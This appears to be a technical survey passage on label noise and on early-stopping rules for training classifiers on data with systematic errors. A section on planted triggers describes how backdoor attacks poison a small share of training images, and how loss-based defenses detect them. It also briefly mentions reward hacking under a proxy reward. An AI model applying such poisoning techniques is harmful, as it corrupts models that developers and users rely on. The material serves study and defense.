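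The damage can extend to a network's internal features. In a second experiment, the team trained three networks that take graphs (sets of points joined by lines) as input. The correct label was the largest value attached to any point, but the systematic errors replaced it with the largest number of lines at any point. The team then kept each network's internal features and fitted a new linear output to them using a small set of clean labels. This cut the test error by factors of about ten and a thousand for the two networks that suited the correct task. It barely helped the third, which suited the errors better, so that network's features had lost much of the structure needed for the correct task.

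### Human labels on photographs

CIFAR-10N, a set of relabelled CIFAR-10 images that Wei and colleagues collected, allows a direct comparison of human and artificial errors. For each set of human labels, the team generated artificial labels with the same error rates between each pair of categories, but with errors that did not depend on the image. They then trained a ResNet-34 on both kinds. The same network reached 92.92 percent test accuracy when trained on entirely correct labels.

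| Human labels used | Error rate | Test accuracy, human errors | Test accuracy, matching artificial errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three answers | 9.03% | 87.77% | 92.12% |
| First answer | 17.23% | 85.02% | 91.03% |
| Second answer | 18.12% | 86.46% | 90.96% |
| Third answer | 17.64% | 85.16% | 90.98% |
| A wrong answer wherever one exists | 40.21% | 77.69% | 86.69% |

Errors in the majority-vote labels lowered the network's accuracy by about 5 points, while the same number of artificial errors lowered it by less than 1 point. Voting removes most errors that only one worker makes but leaves those that several workers share. The shared errors are probably the most systematic, so early stopping helps less against them, even though voting lowers the overall error rate. On CIFAR-100, where about 40 percent of the human labels are wrong, the effects of human and artificial errors on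 accuracy differed by only 1.20 points.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that the networks learned the workers' patterns. Lim, Larson and Leach (2024) tested for this in *Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise*. Using the first-answer labels, they chose a group made up of the mislabeled images and an equal number of correctly labeled ones. They then trained 1,500 ResNet-34 networks, each without a random 30 percent of the group. For each image in the group, they could compare how often networks predicted its given label with and without training on that image. A network that predicts a wrong label only after training on that image has memorized the label. If it also predicts the wrong label without training on the image, it must have learned the error from other images.

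More human errors than artificial ones fell into this last group, with both probabilities above 0.6. Overall, artificial errors had low memorization scores more often than human errors did, which surprised the team. The separate probabilities showed that the networks often failed to fit the artificial errors at all, even when those errors were in the training set, so the low scores did not mean that artificial errors were easier to learn.

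The errors that networks learned from other images also lay close together. Lim and colleagues mapped the images with CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and texts that places similar pictures near one another. Among the deer, some of which looked more like moose, they found a tight group that workers had often labelled "horse". They found another of airplanes labelled "ship" or "bird".

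Such groups undermine the explanation for why networks learn correct labels first, because it requires correct labels to outnumber wrong ones among similar images. Suppose 100 of 1,000 deer look like moose, and workers label 70 of these 100 "horse" and every other deer correctly. Only 7 percent of all the deer labels are wrong, but 70 percent are wrong within the moose-like group. If the network can tell this group apart early in training, it learns the wrong label for it first, despite the low overall error rate.

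To see how much this matters for training, the team compared artificial errors that filled small clusters with artificial errors placed along the boundaries between categories. With 35 percent of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, every training method they tried did worse on the clustered errors, by 4.54 to 8.96 points. This suggests that the location of errors can matter as much as their number, although real human errors occur both in clusters and near boundaries.

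The gap seems to persist for most images in CIFAR-10N. *Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* (2025) tracked the predictions of a network trained on human labels for CIFAR-10. Early in training, its confidence usually rose fastest for the true category, even on images that workers had mislabelled. The paper attributes this to the correct labels, which are in the majority and so dominate the early gradients.

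The results for early-learning regularization, Liu, Razavian and colleagues' method of holding a network to its early predictions, agree with this. It was the exception among the methods Wei and colleagues compared on CIFAR-10, doing 0.51 to 1.64 points better on human errors than on the matching artificial ones. If the network had learned most of the workers' errors early on, holding it to its early predictions would have preserved those errors too. On this dataset, systematic errors narrow the gap and close it in some clusters, but early predictions are still mostly worth keeping.

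### Product listings

Errors in text data from an online marketplace look considerably worse. *AlleNoise* (Rączkowska, Osowska-Kurczab and colleagues, 2024) contains 502,310 product titles in 5,692 categories from the Polish site Allegro. About 15 percent of the products were in the wrong category, such as a phone listed under phone batteries. Customer complaints and checks by the company's own experts revealed these errors and supplied the correct categories.

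The team made four artificial versions of the data, also with 15 percent wrong labels. One assigned products to random categories, and another moved them to the next category in the list. The third swapped neighbors in the category tree, such as summer and winter tires, and the fourth swapped the categories that a classifier most often confused. They then fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, for ten epochs on each version.

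They also held out some mislabelled products and measured the share for which the model predicted the same wrong category as the site. The model had never seen these products, so memorizing individual training labels would not have helped it repeat the errors. The table gives the range of this share across all the training methods they compared, and the test accuracy of ordinary training.

| Errors in 15% of the labels | Held-out errors that the model repeated | Test accuracy |
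|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.85% |
| Random category | Close to 0% | 71.97% |
| Next category in the list | Close to 0% | 71.92% |
| Neighbor in the category tree | 2–8% | 71.77% |
| Category most often confused | 2–8% | 70.75% |
| Real listing errors | Up to 70% | 63.71% |

Rączkowska and colleagues call the repeated errors memorization, but a model that makes the same mistake on unseen products has learned a pattern. The 70 percent figure is probably too high as a measure of how much of that pattern came from the wrong labels, because a model trained only on correct labels would sometimes make the same understandable mistakes as sellers, such as listing a ceiling dome as a pendant lamp. The test accuracies don't have this problem, because the model trained on correct labels was given the same products. The real errors lowered test accuracy by 11 points, compared with 3 or 4 for the artificial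 ones.

These errors are also concentrated in a few categories. Sellers often list safety shoes under derby shoes, ankle boots or "other", so the model sees few correctly labelled safety shoes. All-season tires are often listed under summer tires, which distorts what the model learns about summer tires. In many categories, more than half of the labels are wrong, so early training favors the wrong labels rather than the correct ones it usually favors.

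With every method, the model repeated a growing share of the errors as training went on, so earlier checkpoints repeated fewer of them. But the reported accuracies all come from the last checkpoint, so they don't show whether an earlier one was better overall. Early-learning regularization, which holds the model to its early predictions, provides indirect evidence. It raised accuracy by about 1.3 points on average for the three artificial patterns but by only 0.01 points for the real errors, probably because the early predictions already included many of the sellers' mistakes.

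The study covers only BERT-type classifiers, which are small compared with current language models. A larger model might have learned in pretraining what a safety shoe is, and so learn the correct category faster, but it might equally learn the sellers' habitual labeling errors faster.

### Web labels

Labels also often come from the text around images on the web, or from the search query that found them. In *Beyond Synthetic Noise*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2020) studied the errors in such labels at controlled rates. They used two well-labelled collections, Mini-ImageNet with 100 everyday categories and Stanford Cars with 196 kinds of car. They replaced between 5 and 80 percent of the images with pictures that Google's image search had returned for the category but that human annotators had judged not to belong to it. For comparison, they gave random wrong labels to the same shares of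 the original images.

With random labels, accuracy peaked early and then fell, as usual, and it fell further at higher error rates. The fall was much smaller with web labels, and close to zero on Stanford Cars. Jiang and colleagues concluded that networks "may not learn patterns first" on web labels, and that early stopping may not work as well there, especially for fine distinctions such as those between car models.

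The practical advice seems sound, since the fall from peak to final accuracy is what a perfectly timed stop could save. The evidence does not fully support the claim about the order of learning, because the fall would also be small if the network learned the web errors late but they did little harm. Other results from the same study make this plausible. The table shows the peak accuracy of ordinary training, averaged over error rates from 0 to 80 percent.

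| Collection and training | Random errors | Web errors |
|---|---|---|
| Mini-ImageNet, from scratch | 58.3% | 64.9% |
| Mini-ImageNet, fine-tuned | 82.3% | 81.6% |
| Stanford Cars, from scratch | 53.8% | 77.7% |
| Stanford Cars, fine-tuned | 70.0% | 82.4% |

The web errors were much less harmful in three of the four cases. Unlike a mislabelled photograph from the original collection, a wrong search result often resembles the category it came from or belongs to none of the categories. If a network learns to label a picture of a dashboard as a car model, that error may never affect its accuracy on a test set of whole cars. Separating the two explanations would require tracking the network's predictions on the wrong images, many of which have no correct category.

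In either case, the order of learning is less useful to methods that rely on it to tell correct labels from wrong ones. The team's method, MentorMix, gives more weight to low-loss examples, which tend to be correctly labelled, and blends them with other examples. On Mini-ImageNet with half the labels wrong, it improved peak accuracy by 16.3 percent for random errors and by 2.4 percent for web errors.

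### Planted triggers

The clearest reversal comes from backdoor attacks. An attacker adds a trigger, such as a small checkerboard in one corner, to some training images and usually relabels them as a chosen category. The trained model classifies ordinary images normally but predicts the attacker's category whenever the trigger appears.

Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, applied nine backdoor attacks to 10 percent of the CIFAR-10 training images and tracked the average loss on poisoned and clean images separately. In all nine cases, the loss fell much faster on the poisoned images during the first few epochs. For six attacks, it was almost zero after two epochs. For the other three, it fell more slowly, but still faster than on the clean images. These three were SIG, which overlays a wave pattern on the image, and FC and LBA, which work through the network's internal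 features.

The pattern fits the formula for frequency and strength. The loss on poisoned images fell faster when more images were poisoned or the attack was more effective. Rare triggers can work too. In a separate test, four of six attacks succeeded nearly every time with only 0.5 percent of the images poisoned. In the linear model, a feature that rare would need a squared strength of 200 to be learned as fast as correct structure whose λ is 1. A trigger can be that strong because it always goes with the same label and, unlike a cat, looks the same in every image.

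Two of the nine attacks, SIG and one called the clean-label attack, add the trigger only to images that already belong to the target category, so the labels stay correct. The network learned those poisoned images faster as well. The speed therefore comes from the regularity of the trigger, whether or not the label is wrong.

Early stopping would make matters worse here, since a checkpoint from epoch two would contain the backdoor and only part of the correct structure. Li, Koren and colleagues instead used how quickly the network learns each image to identify the poisoned ones. Simply discarding the images with the lowest loss doesn't work, because some poisoned images keep a high loss, and two of the attacks can succeed with as few as 50 or 100 poisoned images left in the data. After about 20 epochs, many clean images have a low loss too.

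Their method first widens the difference in loss between clean and poisoned images. Early in training, whenever an image's loss falls below 0.5, the program reverses that image's gradient to push the loss back up. Clean images stay near the threshold, but the loss on many poisoned ones falls so fast that it drops below the threshold anyway. The program then sets aside the 1 percent of images with the lowest loss. For the rest of the run, it trains normally on the other 99 percent and raises the loss on the 1 percent, which breaks the link between trigger and category. The team reports that this 1 percent was enough even when half of the data was poisoned.

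An attacker who knows about the defense can try to make the trigger slower to learn, as the SIG, FC and LBA attacks already do to some extent. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which compares 12 attacks and 16 defenses, describes the field as an arms race in which new attacks quickly invalidate the observations behind each defense. Ordinary annotators don't choose their mistakes to be easy to learn, so few human errors will be learned as fast as a trigger. Errors from import scripts, weaker models used as annotators and exploitable rewards could come closer to that speed, because these sources can repeat the same mistake whenever the same cue appears.

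### Easy errors and hard correct labels

A single learning time for the structure and another for the errors don't capture how much individual examples vary. An image of a fluffy white cat mislabelled "dog" may look so much like a dog that the network predicts "dog" after a few epochs, because it has seen correctly labelled dogs. A correctly labelled hairless cat resembles few other cats, so the network may need many epochs to get it right. If training stops between those two points, the model will have learned the wrong label for the fluffy cat but not the correct label for the hairless one.

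Yuan, Feng and Liu (2023) measured this overlap in *Late Stopping*. They ranked 45,000 CIFAR-10 training images, about 18,000 of them mislabeled, by when a network first predicted each image's given label for several epochs in a row. The errors were random in one run and systematic in the other, where the researchers generated them from the content of each image. The counts below follow from their reported precision figures.

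| | Random errors | Systematic errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among the first 10,000 images learned | about 450 | about 1,810 |
| Wrong labels among the first 25,000 images learned | about 1,610 | about 4,620 |
| Share of all wrong labels learned by then | 9% | 26% |
| Share of all correct labels learned by then | 87% | 75% |

With systematic errors, the network had learned four times as many wrong labels among its first 10,000 images. By the time it had learned 25,000, it had fitted a quarter of all the errors and was still missing a quarter of the correct labels. Stopping earlier would exclude more errors but also more correct labels, many of them for rare kinds of example. A model for rare diseases or unusual accents, for example, could lose the cases that were hardest to collect.

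Some wrong labels are easier to learn than the right ones. Yuan and colleagues examined mislabelled images that their method for removing errors had missed, and ranked them by how early the network learned them. The average rank was about 22,300 out of 45,000 with the wrong labels and about 28,500 after the team corrected them, so the network learned the correct labels later. The errors in this run were random, which shows that even a random label sometimes names a category the image resembles. Because the researchers selected images that had escaped removal, the result shows that such cases exist but not how common they are.

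The slowest examples are much easier to sort. In both runs, more than 99 percent of the last 5,000 images the network learned had wrong labels. Late Stopping therefore trains well past the point where early stopping would end the run, discards the examples learned last, and retrains from scratch on the rest. Each round removes more errors and keeps most of the hard but correct examples.

On the CIFAR-10N labels with 40 percent errors, the method could halve the error rate while discarding less than 1 percent of the correct labels. Final test accuracy was 85.24 percent, compared with 77.69 percent for ordinary training. On harder data, CIFAR-100 with systematic errors, halving the error rate meant discarding almost 8 percent of the correct labels. A run on CIFAR-100 took 9.5 hours, compared with 3.3 hours for a common alternative that trains two networks side by side.

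*Enhanced Sample Selection with Confidence Tracking* addresses the same problem by tracking how the network's confidence changes during training. A hard correct example and a mislabelled one can have equally high loss, but confidence in the given label should grow relative to the other categories when the label is correct, whereas confidence in the true category usually grows faster when the label is wrong. This helps with hard examples as long as confidence in the true category rises first, which may not happen for the cat that looks like a dog. Both kinds of filter are therefore most likely to miss the errors that a network learns soonest, and early stopping on the filtered data can do little about those.

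## Choosing the stopping point without clean labels

To benefit from the learning-speed gap, a developer has to choose a checkpoint from after the model has learned the correct labels but before it learns the errors. A developer who has clean labels can hold some out and keep the checkpoint that scores best on them. Otherwise, the signal for when to stop has to come from held-out labels that also contain errors, or from the training run itself. Developers can use several such signals to find good stopping points when the errors are random, but each signal depends on an assumption that may not hold when the errors are systematic.

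### A validation set with errors in it

The easiest approach is to hold out part of the training data, errors included, and apply the patience rule to it. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* did this with a patience of ten epochs.

This sounds circular, since the errors that mislead training also corrupt the test. For symmetric noise, though, a short calculation shows that wrong labels lower the scores without changing the ranking. Let *A* be a checkpoint's clean accuracy, ε the error rate and *K* the number of categories. When the model is right about an image, its prediction matches the given label if the annotator was right too, which has probability 1 − ε. When the model is wrong, its prediction matches only if the annotator happened to make the same mistake, which has probability ε/(*K* − 1). Together,

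noisy accuracy = (1 − ε)*A* + ε(1 − *A*)/(*K* − 1)

Each additional point of clean accuracy raises the noisy accuracy by 1 − ε*K*/(*K* − 1) points, which is positive as long as ε is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, or 90 percent for ten categories. With ten categories and 20 percent wrong labels, a model with 90 percent clean accuracy scores 72.2 percent and one with 80 percent scores 64.4 percent, so the better model still scores higher. When the researchers trained a network on MNIST with 36 percent symmetric noise, its clean and noisy accuracies after each epoch lay almost exactly on the predicted line.

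Wrong labels make the comparison less precise. A 10-point difference in clean accuracy shrinks to 7.8 points when 20 percent of the labels are wrong and to 1.1 points when 80 percent are, while the random variation in each score stays about the same. If a model is right 90 percent of the time, 1,000 noisy labels estimate its accuracy about as precisely as 270 clean labels when 20 percent are wrong, and about as precisely as 7 when 80 percent are wrong.

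The paper proves that only symmetric noise with the same error rate everywhere preserves the ranking for every dataset and every set of models. Other kinds of error can change it. Suppose each category has one neighbor, and annotators give 40 percent of images the neighbor's label. One model is right 80 percent of the time and always picks the neighbor when it is wrong. Another is right 85 percent of the time and picks other categories when it is wrong. On the noisy labels, the first scores 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56 percent and the second scores 0.6 × 85 = 51 percent, so validation selects the worse model.

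The ranking can also change when some images are harder to label than others. Suppose annotators never mislabel the easy half of the images but mislabel 40 percent of the hard half, choosing among ten categories at random.

| | Easy half | Hard half | Clean accuracy | Noisy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 100% | 70% | 85% | 71.7% |
| Model 2 | 90% | 84% | 87% | 70.6% |

Model 1 is worse overall but scores higher because it does best where the labels are reliable. In the general formula, this effect appears as an extra term proportional to the covariance, across images, between the label error rate and the model's accuracy.

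A weaker condition matters more in practice. Errors are class-preserving if, for every input, the correct label is still the one that annotators are most likely to give. When errors are class-preserving and one checkpoint is as good as any model could be, that checkpoint also has the best expected score on noisy labels. Real training runs rarely produce such a checkpoint, but the condition was still relevant in an experiment on MNIST in which the researchers confused digits within groups of three. Noisy and clean validation led to equally good checkpoints until the error setting passed 33 percent, where a wrong label becomes more common than the right one for some digits and the condition fails, and the results diverged immediately after that.

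The main experiments covered ten noisy datasets and six loss functions. In 93 percent of the 60 combinations, noisy validation did at least as well as clean validation or came within the range of uncertainty. On MNIST with 80 percent of the labels redrawn at random and cross-entropy loss, test accuracy was 34.18 percent after training to the end, 88.43 percent with noisy validation and 88.34 percent with clean validation. The criterion is lenient because three runs per setting leave wide ranges. In one case, the ranges around averages of 53.93 and 75.10 percent overlap because the first had a standard deviation of nearly 28 points.

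Stopping based on noisy validation labels beat training to the end in 75 percent of the combinations. The exceptions include CIFAR-10 with 40 percent class-dependent errors, where full training did better than stopping with either noisy or clean validation labels for all six loss functions. Since even clean labels did worse there, the patience setting probably ended training too early, after ten epochs without improvement but before accuracy recovered. Test error can rise and then fall again late in training, a pattern called double descent. The researchers recommend more patience when few labels are wrong.

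These results are better than the theorems would suggest, apparently because of how neural networks learn. The researchers also used noisy validation to choose the depth of a decision tree, a model that classifies by a series of yes-or-no questions, on artificial data with about 42 percent of the labels moved to a neighboring category. The chosen tree was 18 points less accurate than the best one. For a neural network on the same data, noisy and clean accuracy peaked at almost the same epoch. The researchers' partial explanation is that every kind of mistake a network makes becomes less frequent until about the same epoch and more frequent afterward. If so, noisy accuracy peaks at that epoch however often annotators make each kind of mistake, provided the errors are class-preserving.

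One of the ten datasets had systematic errors. The researchers trained a linear classifier on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten characters, and replaced a share of the training labels with its outputs, which were wrong 72 percent of the time. With cross-entropy, test accuracy was 91.55 percent using noisy validation labels, 92.35 percent using clean ones and 91.50 percent after full training. Noisy validation improved on full training by only 0.05 points, but this was a weak test because even clean validation improved on it by only 0.85.

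### Changes in predictions

A validation set takes examples away from training. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, proposed a rule called Label Wave that needs none. After every epoch, a program counts the training images whose predicted category has changed since the epoch before:

PC*ₜ* = number of images *i* for which *ŷᵢ*(*t*) ≠ *ŷᵢ*(*t* − 1)

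Here *ŷᵢ*(*t*) is the category that the network predicts for image *i* after epoch *t*. The count doesn't use the given labels. Because the count fluctuates, the program averages it over the last *k* epochs and applies the patience rule to this average rather than to the validation error.

Suppose the counts from epoch 2 to epoch 9 are 20, 14, 10, 8, 9, 11, 12 and 12 thousand. With *k* = 2, the averages from epoch 3 onward are 17, 12, 9, 8.5, 10, 11.5 and 12 thousand. The lowest is at epoch 6, so with a patience of three the run ends after epoch 9 and the developer keeps the model from epoch 6. Averaging protects against chance dips but can delay the stopping point a little. In this example, the raw count was lowest at epoch 5.

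The count falls at first because the network's predictions settle as it learns the correct structure. When it starts to fit wrong labels, its predictions for other images also change. Yuan and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 40 percent symmetric noise and checked which correctly labelled images it classified correctly for eight epochs in a row. After the best stopping point, more than half of the correctly labelled images failed this test. Much later, the predictions settled again as the network memorized individual labels. Label Wave uses the first low point because the count may fall even lower once memorization is nearly complete.

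The table compares the checkpoints that Label Wave chose with the best ones in the same runs, which could be identified only with the test labels. All rows are for CIFAR-10. Rows marked "image-dependent" use synthetic label errors based on each image's content.

| Errors in the training labels | Test accuracy, best checkpoint | Test accuracy, Label Wave |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 40% | 79.99% | 79.54% |
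| Symmetric, 80% | 37.46% | 37.08% |
| Image-dependent, 20% | 84.28% | 83.99% |
| Image-dependent, 40% | 77.69% | 76.81% |
| Image-dependent, 80% | 20.59% | 20.08% |
| Human, about 40% | 76.23% | 75.98% |

Label Wave came within a point of the best checkpoint in every row and on Clothing1M, the collection of shop photographs. But this gap does not measure how good the best checkpoint is. With 80 percent image-dependent errors, the rule lost only half a point, yet the model it chose was wrong about four pictures in five because training had produced no good checkpoint.

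Label Wave also did better than noisy validation. With 40 percent symmetric noise, it reached 81.61 percent, while noisy validation reached 80.29 percent with 5 percent of the data held out and 77.38 percent with 30 percent held out. Much of this advantage comes from training on all the data, and a developer could recover some of it by using validation to find the stopping epoch and then retraining on all the data for that many epochs. The signal itself also seems good. When Yuan and colleagues computed both measures on equally large sets of images, Label Wave's ranking of checkpoints agreed more closely with their test accuracy than noisy validation's did.

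The rule works only if there is a visible phase in which fitting the annotation errors disturbs the model's other predictions. Yuan and colleagues say it doesn't apply when there are very few or no errors, and may fail when other techniques already suppress memorization. They add that early stopping may not be needed in those cases.

*An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* separately compares Label Wave, noisy validation and a third rule on multilayer perceptrons with random label errors. The third rule stops when a measure of the network's statistical complexity peaks. With up to 40 percent wrong labels, the complexity rule lost 0.2 to 0.4 points compared with the best epoch, and the other two did about as well. At higher error rates, Label Wave and noisy validation lost at most a few points, while the complexity rule lost as much as 60.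 The study used clean labels to choose among 16 versions of the rules that need no labels. A developer without clean labels would have to guess settings such as *k* and the patience.

### Readiness to fit random labels

Another signal is how quickly a network learns labels known to be meaningless. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Track Memorization*, Forouzesh, Sedghi and Thiran (2022) observed that good models are slow to fit such labels. They trained one GoogLeNet, a convolutional network, on clean CIFAR-10 labels and another on labels with 50 percent noise, then trained each on a single picture of a deer labelled "cat". The network trained on clean labels, which had a test accuracy of 95.36 percent, took 99 steps to change its answer to "cat", while the other, with 58.35 percent, took two.

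Their measure, susceptibility, makes a cheaper version of this test during training. The developer takes one batch of images, from the training set or from unlabelled data, and assigns each a random label. After every epoch, a program copies the network, trains the copy for one step on this batch and records how far the batch's loss falls. It then discards the copy, so the test doesn't affect the real run. Susceptibility is the average fall so far:

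ζ(*t*) = (1/*t*) Σ [*L̃*(θ_τ) − *L̃*(θ̃_τ)], summed over epochs τ = 1 to *t*

*L̃* is the loss on the randomly labelled batch, θ_τ is the network's parameters after epoch τ, and θ̃_τ is the copy's parameters after its extra step. Averaging keeps the measure informative late in a run, when a small learning rate makes each step tiny. It also makes the measure slow to react, because after 50 epochs a new measurement counts for only 2 percent of the average.

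A network that gives the same answer for every image memorizes nothing and so also has low susceptibility, so Forouzesh and colleagues looked for low susceptibility together with high training accuracy. They trained many networks with different designs and settings on CIFAR-10 with 50 percent label noise. Those with below-average susceptibility and above-average training accuracy had a mean test accuracy of 76.15 percent. A similar selection that used the true labels reached 77.93 percent. Across networks, susceptibility had a correlation of 0.88 with the share of wrong labels they had fitted.

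A developer would use the measure for early stopping by keeping a checkpoint from just before the measure rises sharply. In a ResNet, it rose sharply when the network began to fit the wrong labels in the training set. In an EfficientNet, another convolutional design, it did not rise sharply, and the last checkpoint had fitted the fewest wrong labels. The paper's main selection method compares networks with a group average, so a developer with a single run has no equally clear threshold.

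Susceptibility also helped to select accurate networks on real data. On CIFAR-10 with human labels, about 9 percent of them wrong, networks selected for high training accuracy and low susceptibility averaged 87.2 percent test accuracy, compared with 85.44 percent for networks with equally high training accuracy but high susceptibility. Forouzesh and colleagues conclude that their measure tracks memorization even when errors depend on the image. That goes a little beyond the evidence, because in the tests on real data they could not check which wrong labels each network had fitted.

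### Stopping at a known error rate

A developer who doesn't know which labels are wrong may still have a fair idea of how many are. Song and colleagues based a stopping rule on that estimate. They aim to stop training when precision equals recall. Precision is the share of the labels fitted so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all correct labels that the network has fitted. Precision starts high and falls during training, while recall starts low and approaches 100 percent.

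One rule is to stop training when the training error has fallen to the share of labels that are wrong. If 400 of 1,000 labels are wrong, training ends when the network matches 600 of the given labels. Suppose 540 of those 600 are correct. Precision, the share of fitted labels that are correct, is then 540 out of 600, or 90 percent. Recall, the share of correct labels that are fitted, is also 540 out of 600. The two are always equal at this point because the number of fitted labels equals the number of correct labels in the dataset.

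The rule therefore finds the crossing by counting, regardless of the order in which the network fits the labels, but the model's quality at that point depends on the order. Both measures would reach 100 percent only if the network fitted every correct label before any wrong one. In the *Late Stopping* experiments, shortly before this rule would have ended the run, the network had already fitted about a tenth of the wrong labels when the errors were random and about a quarter when they were systematic.

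Underestimating the error rate makes training run too long. If the developer in the example believed that only 20 percent of the labels were wrong, training would continue until the network had fitted 800 labels. Only 600 labels are correct, so at least 200 of the fitted labels would be wrong. Even with the true error rate, Song and colleagues got higher test errors with this rule than with a validation set of 1,000 clean images. They suggest stopping a little before the crossing.

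A developer who knows the error rate can also use it to separate examples by loss. Correct labels usually have a lower loss partway through training, so if 40 percent of labels were wrong, the developer would trust the 60 percent of examples with the lowest loss. Song and colleagues compared the losses of correct and wrong labels on CIFAR-100 when training accuracy reached 50 percent. With symmetric noise, which spreads errors evenly across the other categories, the losses were well separated. When all mislabeled examples from a category had the same wrong label, the losses overlapped heavily because the network fitted those errors sooner. The losses also overlapped in a set of food photographs from the web with 18.4 percent wrong labels.

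The full method, Prestopping, uses the stopped network to clean the data. Training resumes only on examples whose given label matches the network's most frequent prediction over the last ten epochs, and the method updates this "safe set" as the predictions change. On CIFAR-100 with 40 percent errors, more than 99 percent of the labels in the safe set were correct after epoch 80 for symmetric noise, and more than 94 percent when all the errors in a category had the same wrong label. On two datasets with real errors, Prestopping and a variant of it lowered test error by 0.4 to 8.2 points compared with other methods, but those tests used 3,824 and 5,000 clean validation images to choose the stopping points. Systematic errors can also enter the safe set. If the network learned an error before the stop, the wrong label will match its predictions, and the second phase will train on it again.

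### Different stopping points for different layers

The rules so far choose one stopping point for the whole network. Bai, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Improving Early Stopping for Learning with Noisy Labels*, found that wrong labels damage layers near the output sooner than layers near the input. They trained a ResNet-18 on noisy CIFAR-10 labels for different numbers of epochs, froze its first layers, and retrained the rest from scratch on clean labels. The accuracy after retraining measured how useful the frozen layers still were. When they froze only the earlier layers, accuracy peaked after relatively long noisy training and fell little after that. It peaked sooner and fell further when they froze later layers too.

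Their method, progressive early stopping, trains the later layers for less time. On CIFAR-10, they first trained the whole network for 25 epochs. They then froze the early layers, reset the last block and the output layer to random values, and trained these for 7 epochs. Finally, they reset the output layer alone and trained it for 5 more. The table shows the results before and after the extra steps. Precision is the share of correct labels among the training examples where the network's prediction matches the given label.

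| Errors in the training labels | Test accuracy, one stopping point | Test accuracy, progressive | Precision, one stopping point | Precision, progressive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, 20% | 82.55% | 85.87% | 98.81% | 98.96% |
| Symmetric, 50% | 70.76% | 75.87% | 94.65% | 95.46% |
| One wrong category, 45% | 60.62% | 62.40% | 72.53% | 72.99% |
| Image-dependent, 20% | 84.41% | 86.58% | 98.70% | 98.52% |
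| Image-dependent, 40% | 74.73% | 77.07% | 90.77% | 90.63% |

Accuracy improved in every row, although for errors toward one wrong category the gain was smaller than the variation between runs. For image-dependent errors, precision stayed the same or fell slightly, and accuracy rose because the network recovered more of the correct labels. Progressive stopping thus makes better use of the early state without removing more of the systematic errors, probably because the later layers relearn from the same labels and can pick up the same patterns again within a few epochs. Progressive stopping also assumes that the early layers are still sound. When Li, Zhang and colleagues introduced systematic errors that suited a network's design, the errors damaged its internal features.

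The method replaces one stopping point with three, and Bai and colleagues name the extra settings as its main limitation. The best values were similar for most kinds of error in their tests, so a developer might reuse them on similar data. However, a developer who follows a fixed schedule can't tell from it whether the values suit a new dataset, and stopping times scaled to dataset size have the same problem. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* raises the question of how to choose the training times without clean labels. In their main comparison, Bai and colleagues held out 10 percent of the noisy data as a validation set, so the conditions on noisy validation apply here too.

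### When the validation labels share the errors

Suppose a rule mislabels 20 percent of the inputs, and the training and validation labels both follow it. A model that gives the true answer everywhere scores 80 percent on the validation set. A model that has learned the rule as well scores 100 percent, although it is wrong about a fifth of all inputs. More generally, if a model has learned the errors on a share *q* of the affected inputs and is right everywhere else, then

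validation accuracy = 80 + 20*q* percent, and true accuracy = 100 − 20*q* percent

For each point of true accuracy the model loses, its validation score rises by a point. More validation data doesn't help, because it only makes the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise. Class-preservation fails here even though 80 percent of all labels are correct, because the condition applies to each input separately and the most likely label on the affected inputs is wrong.

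In the invented example, cats on leads make up 10 percent of the dataset, and the linear model starts to call them dogs at about *t* = 8. Its true accuracy then falls from 100 to 90 percent, while its accuracy on the validation labels rises from 90 to 100 percent. The patience rule would therefore select a checkpoint after *t* = 8 instead of one from the useful interval, between *t* = 3 and *t* = 8. If the data also contained random errors, the validation score would still fall once the model began to memorize those, so noisy validation can protect against random errors while favoring checkpoints that have learned the systematic ones.

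The same problem arises when a weaker model supplies both sets of labels, or when a developer uses only the proxy reward to predict when reward hacking will begin.

Signals that use no validation set avoid this reversed score, but they can't reliably identify the errors. Suppose two developers have the same images and labels, and every animal on a lead is labelled "dog". One wants to classify species, so the cats on leads are mislabelled. The other runs a park that applies its rules for dogs to any animal on a lead, so the labels are right. Prediction changes, susceptibility and training error depend only on the images, the given labels and the network. They are the same for both developers at every step, so any rule based on them picks the same checkpoint for both. A checkpoint from before *t* = 8 suits the first developer, and a later one suits the second. A rule can favor patterns that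 the network learns early, whether or not the developer intended them.

The signals would still fail in different ways. Label Wave might detect the cats on leads, because the network's predictions change for about a tenth of the images around *t* = 8, but it could not detect the watermarked cats in the other invented dataset, because the model classifies them as dogs from the first step. Susceptibility would probably miss both, since a network that has learned a regular but wrong rule can resist fitting random labels as well as one that has learned the right rule.

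The rule based on a known error rate counts fitted labels without distinguishing correct from wrong ones. If 200 of 1,000 labels are wrong, it stops training when the network has fitted 800 labels. If the network has fitted all 200 wrong labels by then, it has fitted only 600 of the 800 correct ones.

The published tests include some systematic errors, and the stopping rules did fairly well on them. On human labels, for instance, Label Wave's checkpoint scored only a fraction of a point below the best one. Most of these human errors leave the correct label dominant among similar images, so an early checkpoint is still good. The results are much weaker evidence of how the rules would handle product categories in which most labels are wrong, or an import script that always makes the same mistake, because such errors can affect every checkpoint in the run.

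### A small set of audited labels

A developer who can check a few labels by hand can estimate the model's accuracy on correct labels, which the other signals don't measure. The standard error of this estimate is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the model's accuracy and *n* is the number of checked examples. Near 80 percent accuracy, the standard error is 4 percentage points with 100 checked examples and about 1.3 points with 1,000.

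One hundred audited labels are enough to expose a large systematic error. In the example of the rule that mislabels 20 percent of inputs, the model that has learned the rule would get about 20 of the 100 audited examples wrong, and the model that predicts the correct labels would get none wrong. On the noisy validation set, the first model would score higher, no matter how large the set is. But 100 labels are too few to choose between neighboring checkpoints whose accuracy differs by one percentage point, and they can miss rare errors. If a systematic error affects 1 percent of inputs, a random sample of 100 has a 37 percent chance of containing no affected examples. A sample of 1,000 would contain about ten.

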